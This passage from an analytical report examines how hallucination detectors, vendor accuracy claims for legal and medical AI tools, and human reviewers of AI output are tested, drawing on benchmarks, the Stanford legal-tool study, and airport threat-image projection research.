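A tester who tries every threshold on the test answers and reports the best one has fitted the check to those answers. To avoid this, the tester can set the threshold using separate data, or use the vendor's default, before looking at any test results.

Rathmayr and colleagues are unusually open about having chosen their best configuration using the test data. They had scored about 944 configurations on the same 2,700 test answers. To estimate how much this inflated their results, they repeatedly chose the best combination of model and settings on one half of the answers and scored it on the other. They estimated a small inflation of 0.002 in AUC and 0.7 percentage points in F1, but luck can have a larger effect on a test with only a few hundred answers.

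The mix of answers in the test mattered far more. At a threshold of 0.5, their best single detector had an F1 of 76.3% across all the test answers, about 35% of which contained an error. On the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained an error, its F1 was about 40%. A check's F1 can therefore fall sharply when a company switches to an assistant that makes fewer errors, even if the check is unchanged.

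AUC was also lower for those two models, at 0.81 and 0.82 compared with 0.89 for all the answers together, so rarer errors don't explain all of this. Mixing answers from weak and strong models raises a detector's AUC, because the detector can separate some right answers from wrong ones just by rating a weak model's answers as more suspicious in general. When AUC was calculated separately for each of the six models, the average was 0.86.

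### Scores on a shared benchmark

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 human-labelled datasets, including *RAGTruth*, to test whether a model can tell if a document supports a claim. It comes from the MiniCheck project, which also maintains the public ranking. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* says that entrants test their own models with a shared program and send in the results. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) took most of its figures from that ranking in October 2025 and added its own model and a few others. The table gives the balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) of some of the best models, along with their results on three of the datasets.

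| Checker | Average of 11 datasets | ExpertQA | *RAGTruth* | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 60.2% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 59.2% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 60.9% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 76.5% | 59.6% | 82.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 59.6% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| HalluGuard-4B | 75.7% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 89.3% |

These six models differ widely in size and purpose, but their average scores are within two points of each other. For each model, the gap between the easiest and hardest datasets is about 30 points. A buyer would therefore learn more by asking which dataset resembles the company's own documents than by asking which model came first. All six models score close to 60% on ExpertQA, which may be because its claims are hard to judge or its labels are debatable.

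A check that averages 77% can also produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a check that catches 77% of them and wrongly flags 23% of supported claims has a precision of about 15%, meaning that only about 15% of the claims it flags are unsupported.

The general-purpose models in the table are old by late-2026 standards. Stronger models can now serve as judges and may well score higher, though the labels limit how high any model can score. Customers of the cloud services would not automatically benefit, and the services' manuals don't name the model behind the check.

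### Auditing the flags by hand

A tester can run a check and then have people examine what it flagged, instead of labelling answers in advance. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller and older model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five passages from European treatment guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times on each question, for a total of 1,920 runs.

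The checker rejected 606 claims. The researchers reviewed them all and found that 284 contradicted the guidelines, while 235 agreed with them and had been rejected by mistake. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different edition. Many of the 606 were repeats from other runs. Counting each claim once leaves 160, of which 59 were real errors and 75 were the checker's mistakes.

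Between a third and a half of the rejections were right, depending on the counting method, though the true share could be somewhat higher. A physician confirmed the claims that the researchers had classed as real errors, but not the 235 they had classed as the checker's mistakes. When GPT-5.4 judged those 235 claims again from the same passages, it agreed with the checker on 113. Either both models misread the guidelines in the same way, or some of the claims classed as the checker's mistakes were real errors.

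Auditing the flagged claims can't show which errors the check missed, so the physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdicts. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included a larger share of doubtful claims. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of 14,274.

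If the checker caught 284 errors and missed about 452, its catch rate was about 39%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 75%. About 5% of the claims were wrong. The checker wrongly rejected only about 2% of the sound claims, but those false alarms made up half of its rejections because sound claims were far more common than wrong ones.

The checker was also inconsistent, so testing a check of this kind only once gives a result that depends partly on chance. More than half of the real errors it caught under a given search method were flagged in only one of the three runs. A single run found between 36% and 41% of the 59 known errors, and three runs together found between 71% and 80%. Both ranges are somewhat too high, because the 59 don't include errors that every run missed.

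Rejected claims went back to GPT-5.4 for rewriting, much as in Microsoft's correction feature. The final answers still contained 49 real errors that the checker was rejecting, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but that figure counts only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. They estimate that the checker also accepted about one wrong claim for every four answers.

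### Comparisons run by vendors

The cloud services appear by name mostly in comparisons by companies that sell a competing check. The most detailed is Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*. The company, which also relabelled the 408 *RAGTruth* answers, took 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centers, paired them with documents from the European Medicines Agency, and had seven language models answer them. People then marked the unsupported passages in the 483 answers.

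| Tool | Share of verdicts on whole answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 62.3% |
| Ragas with GPT-5.2 | 62.0% |
| Google, Microsoft and MiniCheck | between 53.6% and 62.0% |
| Vectara | 53.6% |

This test is better than most in several respects. The questions came from people who needed the answers, the errors occurred naturally, and the documents were long. But Blue Guardrails chose an odd baseline for its accuracy figures, that of flagging every answer, which would score roughly 45%. Flagging none would therefore score roughly 55%, which is higher than Vectara's result and only seven points below Amazon's.

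The way Blue Guardrails set the thresholds may explain why a check scored worse than flagging nothing would. For Vectara, Ragas and Amazon, it tried a range of thresholds on the test answers and kept the one with the highest F1. Tuning on the test data normally inflates a product's score, but the published measure was accuracy, and the two measures can favor opposite settings. With errors in 45% of answers, flagging everything gives an F1 of 62% and an accuracy of 45%, while flagging nothing gives an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 55%. Choosing thresholds by F1 will therefore push a weak check toward flagging too much. Had the company chosen them by accuracy, none of these tools could have scored below 55%, because one of the available settings is to flag nothing.

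Microsoft's check doesn't accept sources longer than 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails tested it on only 294 of the 483 answers, or 61%. Microsoft's score therefore isn't comparable with the others. A hospital with documents like these would have to shorten the sources for about four answers in ten before it could use the check on them.

Blue Guardrails' own score of 94.4% is harder to interpret because the company built the benchmark and decided what counted as an unsupported passage. Its tool may apply that same definition while rival tools apply their own. For locating errors within an answer, the company reports an F1 of 92.3% for its tool and between 22% and 24% for those from Microsoft, Google and MiniCheck. The best detector in the study by Yu and colleagues reached 47.5% on a similar task. Blue Guardrails' tool might be that much better, but an outsider would want to see it tested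 on documents and labels the company had never handled, and to know whether the developers had worked with these 483 answers while building it.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranks its publisher's product first, with a score of 0.766, followed by MiniCheck (0.752), Microsoft (0.648), Vectara (0.632) and Google (0.496). The index labels these scores only "Metric." If the metric is balanced accuracy, Google's check did no better than chance, but if it is F1, the check may have been useful. The index also lists a response time of 0.527 milliseconds for Microsoft's cloud service, which is too fast for a request over the internet, so the unit is presumably seconds. The company concludes from these results that its tool is "ideal for high-stakes applications in finance, legal, and healthcare."

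The rankings contradict each other. MiniCheck nearly came first in the Guardrails AI index, but was among the six tools that scored 62.3% or less in the Blue Guardrails test. Vectara came last of seven in the Blue Guardrails test, but in the study by Yu and colleagues it was the best of the four tools built by others. In all three comparisons, one of which is academic work, the top tool was built by whoever ran the test. Bergeron and colleagues tested their model on a benchmark that others had built, and it ranked seventh.

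These comparisons can still reveal a product's limits, such as Microsoft's trouble with long documents, and give a buyer reason to doubt a rival's marketing claims, but they can't establish how much better the winning product is.

### Tests by people with nothing to sell

Researchers and analysts who don't sell grounding checks have tested some commercial products, though rarely the best-known ones. Yu and colleagues included Vectara's, but they were also promoting their own detector, and Genesys, which sells customer-service software, helped fund the work. *HalluMix* compares seven open and commercial detectors on answers that draw on several documents. In *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, Ermut of the analyst site AIMultiple used 100 answers, half of them wrong, to test three products from companies that sell monitoring software for AI systems. Weights & Biases scored 91% and Arize 90%,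 a difference of one answer. With so small a sample, each score could easily be off by five points. The test did not include the Amazon, Google or Microsoft services, whose scores in this section all come from competitors.

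## How do vendors' claims compare with what outsiders measure?

Vendors' advertising claims are mostly about the finished product and seldom about the grounding check inside it. Vendors have told law firms that a research tool avoids hallucinations, and told hospitals that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs. Outside tests of such claims usually measure the output that reaches the user, so they test the whole product rather than any single safeguard.

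### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched assistants that use RAG to answer lawyers' questions from the companies' databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters official said the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

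Magesh, Surani and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, tested these claims in the spring of 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later drop the ones the tools answered well. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had only the written rules, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them.

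They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information without a source. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
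| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to documents. But when the two Thomson Reuters products answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

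LexisNexis's promise could be literally true and still mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the company's sense because it led to a genuine document.

How much a grounding check can help depends on what caused the error. Poor retrieval likely contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and a grounding check can do little about those. Reasoning errors likely contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. A good grounding check could have caught one of these, in which the tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant.

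#### The dispute over the product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, had no results for Westlaw's assistant because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's own guides, templates and articles. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that critics objected to comparing LexisNexis's general research tool with a narrower product. Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose the company had not intended.

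The study also quoted Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, as saying that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero." Dahn was talking about the Westlaw tool, and the rest of his remark was about invented cases and statutes, a much narrower category than what the study counted as hallucinations.

One of the study's examples supported the critics. The researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that established a right to same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. According to *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, the tool accepted the premise and attributed the dissent to Ginsburg's views on international copyright. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which corrected the mistake.

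LexisNexis (2024) used the first version in its marketing, citing the finding that its rival's tool hallucinated more than twice as often when it gave a direct answer.

The critics were right about the comparison, but the new test did not help Thomson Reuters. After the company granted access, the researchers put the questions to the Westlaw tool in late May. It gave about twice as many accurate answers as the Practical Law tool, and about twice as many hallucinated ones. Length may be part of the reason, because a longer answer has more statements that can be wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

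#### The companies' replies

Thomson Reuters reported, in a reply by Dahn, that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it." The tests used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

That can explain only part of a 48-point difference. The oddest questions in the study were those with a false premise, and the tools were most accurate on them. Hallucinations were common in answers to general research questions, though 20 of those questions came from a bar exam course, and practicing lawyers probably don't ask many like them. Thomson Reuters has not made its test data public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the questions and how much from the grading.

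LexisNexis replied that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than it did, and that its own analysis found a much lower rate. It also said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just as the researchers finished testing the previous one.

The two sides disagree most about citations to real sources that don't support the text. Magesh and colleagues consider these potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) rates the risk as low if the answer is otherwise correct, because a lawyer who reads the cited case will see the problem. Dahn concedes that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer.

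Dahn's argument depends on lawyers doing that reading, and some don't. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters assistant. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the cited cases were real, and the lawyer had left the checking to staff. In October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that errors get past lawyers, but not how often, because nobody counts the filings without errors.

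#### Newer products and newer results

The 2024 percentages are out of date. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released its current CoCounsel in August 2025. Thomson Reuters promotes CoCounsel as "Fiduciary-Grade AI" in its *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Stanford questions on either product, and neither company took part in the Vals AI benchmark, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

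The closest newer test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers a different task. It examines a feature that both companies say compares the laws of all fifty states in minutes. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with a compilation by US Department of Labor attorneys as the answer key. Lexis+ AI was right on 64% of the questions and Westlaw on 58%. Westlaw found 91% of the provisions in the key but wrongly answered yes 596 times, while Lexis+ AI made only 97 such mistakes but found just 29% of the provisions.

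STARA, a tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. The researchers then checked the 181 cases in which STARA's answer was yes and the answer key's was no. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government's attorneys had missed the provision. Correcting these errors raised STARA's score to 92%.

Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial products' scores in the same way, so it isn't fair to compare them with STARA's 92%. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 turned out to be correct. If the sample is typical, a correction would add about four points to Westlaw's score, which would still leave it far behind STARA.

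### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and at least four large Texas hospitals used its product. The Texas attorney general investigated, concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. Under the settlement, the company must explain how it defines and calculates the accuracy figures it advertises.

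The attorney general's announcement didn't include a measured error rate, so the case consists of a claim, an accusation and a denial. But we can calculate how much evidence the claim would need.

Suppose severe errors occur independently, each output having a probability *p* of containing one. The chance that a single output has no severe error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* outputs have none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a sample so large that a product with a rate of *p* would get through it without a severe error only 5% of the time:

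(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, someone would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error in any of them.

If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 summaries in all to support the same claim. If they noticed only 80% of severe errors, they would need a clean sample of 375,000. At five minutes for each summary and its patient record, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one person working full time. A clean sample of 1,000 is more realistic, but it would only support a claim of fewer than 3 severe errors in 1,000, which is 300 times weaker.

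The calculation also optimistically assumes that errors are independent. If the software misreads one hospital's medication template, the same error may appear in hundreds of summaries from that hospital and in none from the sampled hospitals.

A company could save time by having people read only the summaries that an automated check flags. But its error count would then include only what the check catches, and in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, the check probably missed more errors than it caught. The word "severe" is also open to dispute. Omitting a penicillin allergy from a summary could kill a patient, but it may not count as a hallucination because the software made nothing up.

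### Questions with no answer in the documents

A company that buys a RAG product expects it to answer from the company's documents or admit that it can't. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested whether products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai would admit this when given unanswerable questions, meaning questions whose answers are known to be missing from the documents. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, so they were testing competitors' products alongside their own, but they published their logs from the August 2026 tests so that others could recalculate the results.

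They took 1,000 factual questions from a public benchmark, collected one web document for each and loaded the same documents into every product. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer, so they kept those 18 questions as the unanswerable ones. They asked each product the full set three times, which gave 54 unanswerable trials per product. Three language models graded the answers with the products' identities hidden, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time.

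Ordinary accuracy gives a product no reason to decline, because a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero. The authors used a rule that makes guessing costly:

*Q* = *P*(correct) − 4 *P*(wrong)

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and declining scores 0. If the product has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4. Answering is therefore better than declining only when *p* is greater than 0.8. At 60% confidence, answering loses one point on average. With a penalty of *k* instead of 4, the break-even point is *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), so a hospital that wanted to require 90% confidence could set the penalty at 9. Any answer to an unanswerable question also counted as wrong, even if it was true, because the documents couldn't have supported it.

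| | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Share of all questions declined | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 22.2% (12 of 54) | 98.1% (53 of 54) | 16.7% (9 of 54) |
| Factually correct among those answers | 6 of 12 | 33 of 53 | 6 of 9 |
| *Q* | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |

A buyer who compared the three products only on how accurate they were when they answered would see almost no difference. But Google's product nearly always answered, even when the documents didn't contain the information. For those questions it relied on what its model had learned in training, and 20 of its 53 answers (38%) were false, compared with 3% of its answers overall.

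Declining also has a drawback. The published counts imply that CustomGPT.ai's product refused about 10% of the questions that its documents did answer, while OpenAI's refused about 2%. OpenAI's product therefore came first on *Q*, and it stayed first at every tested penalty from 1 to 9. Google's came second at a penalty of 4 but last at 9.

The test had only 18 questions, and each product behaved almost identically in all three rounds, so the 54 trials provide little more information than 18 would. Counted by question, CustomGPT.ai's product answered three that it should have declined and OpenAI's answered four, which is no real difference. The gap between those two products and Google's is far too large to be due to chance.

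The instructions were also unequal. OpenAI's and Google's products received a message that told them to rely on the documents and explained how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's product never received the instruction to decline, because the platform doesn't accept such a message with each question, and the authors noticed this only afterwards. The mistake probably hurt their own product. It also makes Google's result look worse, because Google's product almost never declined despite being instructed to.

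The choice of model may have put Google at a disadvantage. Google's usage limits kept Do Rosario and colleagues from running the more powerful Pro model, so they tested Flash, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Their paper includes no reply from OpenAI or Google. In the abstract, they emphasize the unanswerable questions, where their own product has the lowest figure, but they also name OpenAI's product as the overall winner.

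### Why the figures differ

A vendor and an outsider can honestly publish very different error rates for the same product, often because they count different things. In the legal dispute, one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a source must support the claim for the relevant court, date and stage of proceedings. If a vendor adopted that standard, its product's error rate would rise without any change to the product.

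An error rate can also depend just as much on whether it counts claims or answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In a system that combined keyword search with GPT-5, an average of 1.5% of the claims in an answer were unsupported, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The answers averaged about 18 claims each. If each claim in an 18-claim answer had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, about 24% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985^18), which is close to the measured 20.1%.

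Another of their systems, which used GPT-4 and a different search method, also had an unsupported claim in 20.1% of its answers. But its answers averaged seven claims, so its rate per claim was 3.0%, twice the first system's. Because the two measures can rank systems differently, a vendor can report whichever one makes its system look better.

A tool's hallucination rate also depends on whether the questions it refused are counted. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of all the Stanford questions but on about 45% of those it answered directly. A firm can use the first figure to estimate how often its lawyers will see a false answer, but a lawyer who already has an answer on the screen needs the second.

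Easier test questions can produce a large gap between vendors' and outsiders' results, even if both count errors fairly. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of routine questions and 50% of hard ones. It will score 90.5% if nine questions in ten are routine, and 72.5% if half are. Thomson Reuters wanted to know how its tool handled customers' everyday questions, and only vendors know what their customers ask. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, and they say their percentages don't estimate the error rate across all legal queries.

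A vendor also knows which settings suit its product, and customers may not use them. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions twice, first about all states at once and then about three at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. If LexisNexis tested three states at a time and a customer tested all of them at once, their results would differ by 17 points even if both reported them honestly.

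Products also change after a test, sometimes within days, as with LexisNexis's update in April 2024. New versions are often better, as vendors assume, but *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. Even an improvement on the old test questions may not carry over to others. Outsiders had to type their questions into the vendors' own services, so a vendor could correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The Stanford team kept half of its questions and graded answers unpublished so that a later test could use them.

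### When the gap runs the other way

An outsider's test can make a product look worse than it is. An incomplete answer key from the Department of Labor lowered STARA's score by nine points. Westlaw's survey tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background that Lexis+ AI received. This was a fair test of the product as sold, but it is weak evidence of how well the underlying model understands the law. Vals AI asked each question without follow-up prompts or the products' workflow features, and Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) notes that those features might have improved the results.

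Outside tests can also overstate a product's performance. Graders who miss subtle errors will report too low an error rate, and a vendor that knows about a test can prepare for it. Public trivia questions also inflate scores, because a model may already know the answers. In 33 trials where the documents didn't contain the answer, Google's product answered correctly from its model's memory, and ordinary scoring would have counted each of these in its favor. The model would have had no such memory of a company's private contracts. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, it would probably have made up an answer in that case, though they haven't tested this.

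## How can one test whether human reviewers catch errors?

Companies usually record how many outputs human reviewers approve, how many they override and how long they spend on each. These figures don't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, because they don't include the total number of errors in the outputs.

Suppose a clerk at the bank approves 970 of 1,000 drafts and rejects 30, for an approval rate of 97% and an override rate of 3%. If those 30 were the only drafts with errors, the clerk made no mistakes. A clerk who rejected 30 drafts at random would have the same rates but would stop only about one of the 30 errors.

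Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarizes advice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO advises companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because routine agreement is correct if the system is good enough. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, also recommends that companies log each override with the reason. Someone can then check the reasons to measure what share of the overrides were justified, but the log doesn't record the errors that reviewers approved.

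Time per item can show that a review didn't happen. A clerk who approves a draft in four seconds hasn't compared it with a fee schedule. Two minutes may be long enough for that comparison, but the clerk could have spent the time fixing the grammar instead.

### Skill and readiness to flag

As with a grounding check, a high catch rate may only mean that a clerk flags too much. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell bad drafts from good ones from the readiness to flag them. In this theory, every draft arouses some amount of suspicion, and drafts with errors arouse more on average. The reviewer flags any draft that exceeds a personal threshold. The simplest version assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of draft, and that the two curves have the same width. Then

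*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the two curves, which is 0 for a reviewer who guesses. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold, and a reviewer with a higher *c* is more reluctant to flag.

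The table compares two reviewers who each read 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| *d′* | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 | −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53 |
| *c* | 0.51 | 1.29 |
| Errors approved | 20 | 35 |
| Good drafts rejected | 95 | 19 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 94.6% |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, but A flags drafts more readily. As a result, A's catch rate is twice B's, even though B has higher accuracy. More training on the fee schedule might help both, but B could match A just by flagging more drafts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI often report accuracy and agreement, and so miss shifts in the threshold for flagging.

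Which threshold is better depends on the base rate and on the cost of each kind of mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the rule. In slightly simplified notation, a reviewer should flag a draft when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a bad draft as from a good one, where

*β* = [*P*(good) ÷ *P*(bad)] × [*S*(good) ÷ *S*(bad)]

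For each kind of draft, *S* is the amount at stake, which is the value of the right verdict plus the harm from the wrong one. If 5% of drafts are bad, the first fraction is 19. A reviewer's actual *β* is *e* raised to the power *d′c*, which is about 2.2 for A and 7.2 for B. So A's threshold is right if about 8.6 times as much is at stake in a bad draft as in a good one (19 ÷ 2.2), and B's is right if the ratio is about 2.6. In a hospital the ratio might be higher than 8.6, and then even A would be too reluctant to call a draft bad.

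In a short test, a reviewer may catch every error, which makes *z* infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total number of errors, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

### Planted errors at the airport

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to plant known errors in their normal work. Airports have done this for more than twenty years with threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who presses the alarm button learns at once that the weapon was fake, and then has to examine the bag again without it. If the screener doesn't press the button, the system records a miss. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the method's principles to work on radar operators and industrial inspectors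 in the 1960s.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software inserted weapons into 2.9% of the images.

The researchers first examined reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in detection and not luck. They split each screener's tests into two halves and compared the scores. As long as the average score stayed below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

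*r*₂ = *kr*₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

In the first six months, a test of 93 images had a reliability of 0.7. Reaching 0.9 takes a test 3.9 times as long, or about 360 images. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images and 0.9 required 728, because most screeners were scoring near the top and their scores no longer distinguished them. They may have improved at the job or come to recognize the pictures.

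Buser and colleagues then compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. The scores therefore predict real detection but overestimate it, so a screener who scores 90% on projected weapons will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. Screeners also stop bags for reasons such as too much liquid, so the system had no usable record of false alarms and the researchers couldn't calculate *d′* or *c*.

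Results can also depend on who runs the test. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran with local staff. When a contractor ran the same type of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse, and officials suspected that the earlier tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. GAO later reported that TSA had taken steps to improve its covert testing. A bank could easily have the same problem if its supervisors plant the errors and sit beside the clerks.

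### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. One reason is that people look at fewer objects before they give up, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

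*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report them, with *c* rising by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets, measured by *d′*, showed no reliable change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in *c*, so the true average may be lower. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices.

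All of these experiments involved searching images, and a clerk comparing a draft with a fee schedule may behave differently. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which rarely happens in office work. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people instead begin to count more borderline cases as targets when targets are rare. Still, a test in which half the drafts are wrong probably overestimates the share of errors reviewers would catch in a job where one in fifty is wrong.

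Planting errors to test reviewers makes errors more common, which changes the catch rate being measured. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for two letters, each hidden among similar ones. Targets appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays, and adding 50 test displays that each contained a target raised the overall share to 25%. In one experiment, 80% of the test displays contained the same letter. The students' catch rate for that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their catch rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance.

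A company may welcome the extra vigilance, but the catch rate it measures applies only while it keeps planting errors. If it plants mostly wrong numbers, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong numbers but no better at noticing a missing condition.

### How to plant errors

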